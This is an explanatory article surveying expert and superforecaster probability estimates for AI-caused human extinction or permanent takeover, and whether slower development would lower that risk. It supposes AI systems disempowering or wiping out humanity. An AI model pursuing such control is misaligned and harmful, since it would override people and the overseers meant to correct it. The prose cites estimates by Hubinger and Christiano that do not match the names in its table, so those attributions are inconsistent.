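*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar picture in a broader group when it asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, with 23.5%. Because the question only covered the years to 2030, someone who expects a takeover in 2040 would have had no reason to choose that risk.

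### What individual experts say

Several well-known researchers have given their own probabilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the highest, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) some earlier ones:

| Person | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
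| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no deadline given |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist (in 2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity |

These numbers are for different events, so averaging them makes no sense. They are also easy to misreport. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

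Sceptics less often give numbers. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, told her followers that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger was the people who control the technology. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to the whole choice between apocalypse and redemption. Yann LeCun has said that an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, so three people with very similar expertise disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.

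Experts who speak publicly about extinction are also not a random sample. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among them, Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

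Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, attendees gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried about existential risk than most, though the organisers' question was also slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime.

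### Track record and the effect of speed

Nobody can check estimates of the chance of an AI takeover the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. An AI takeover has never happened, and a permanent one could happen only once. Researchers can at most check whether the people who make these estimates are good at predicting other things.

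The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. AI experts gave a median probability of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also reports. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other but barely changed their minds.

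Superforecasters' success at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to AI, which keeps surprising people. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but people who underestimate the pace of progress may still overestimate the danger.

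Experts who believe there is a risk also disagree about whether speed increases it. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the 2024 survey, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. About half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, but only about a third preferred a slower pace. Some who wanted faster progress may have thought it would not affect the danger, and others that the benefits were worth the risk.

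Marcus Williams's 70% is closer to a claim about speed, because it applies only if nobody regulates or slows AI. But like Christiano's roughly even odds, it comes without an estimate for slower development. If Williams put the risk at 20% with regulation and a slowdown, he would be attributing 50 percentage points to their absence, compared with only five if he put it at 65%.

A pollster could ask people for the chance that AI will ever take permanent control of humanity if development continues at its present pace, and the chance if development takes twice as long. Someone who answered 20% both times would fear AI without thinking that speed mattered, while someone who answered 20% and then 10% would think that slower development reduces the risk. The question has to say "ever" because, with a deadline, people might give a lower second answer only because they expected AI to take control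 later.
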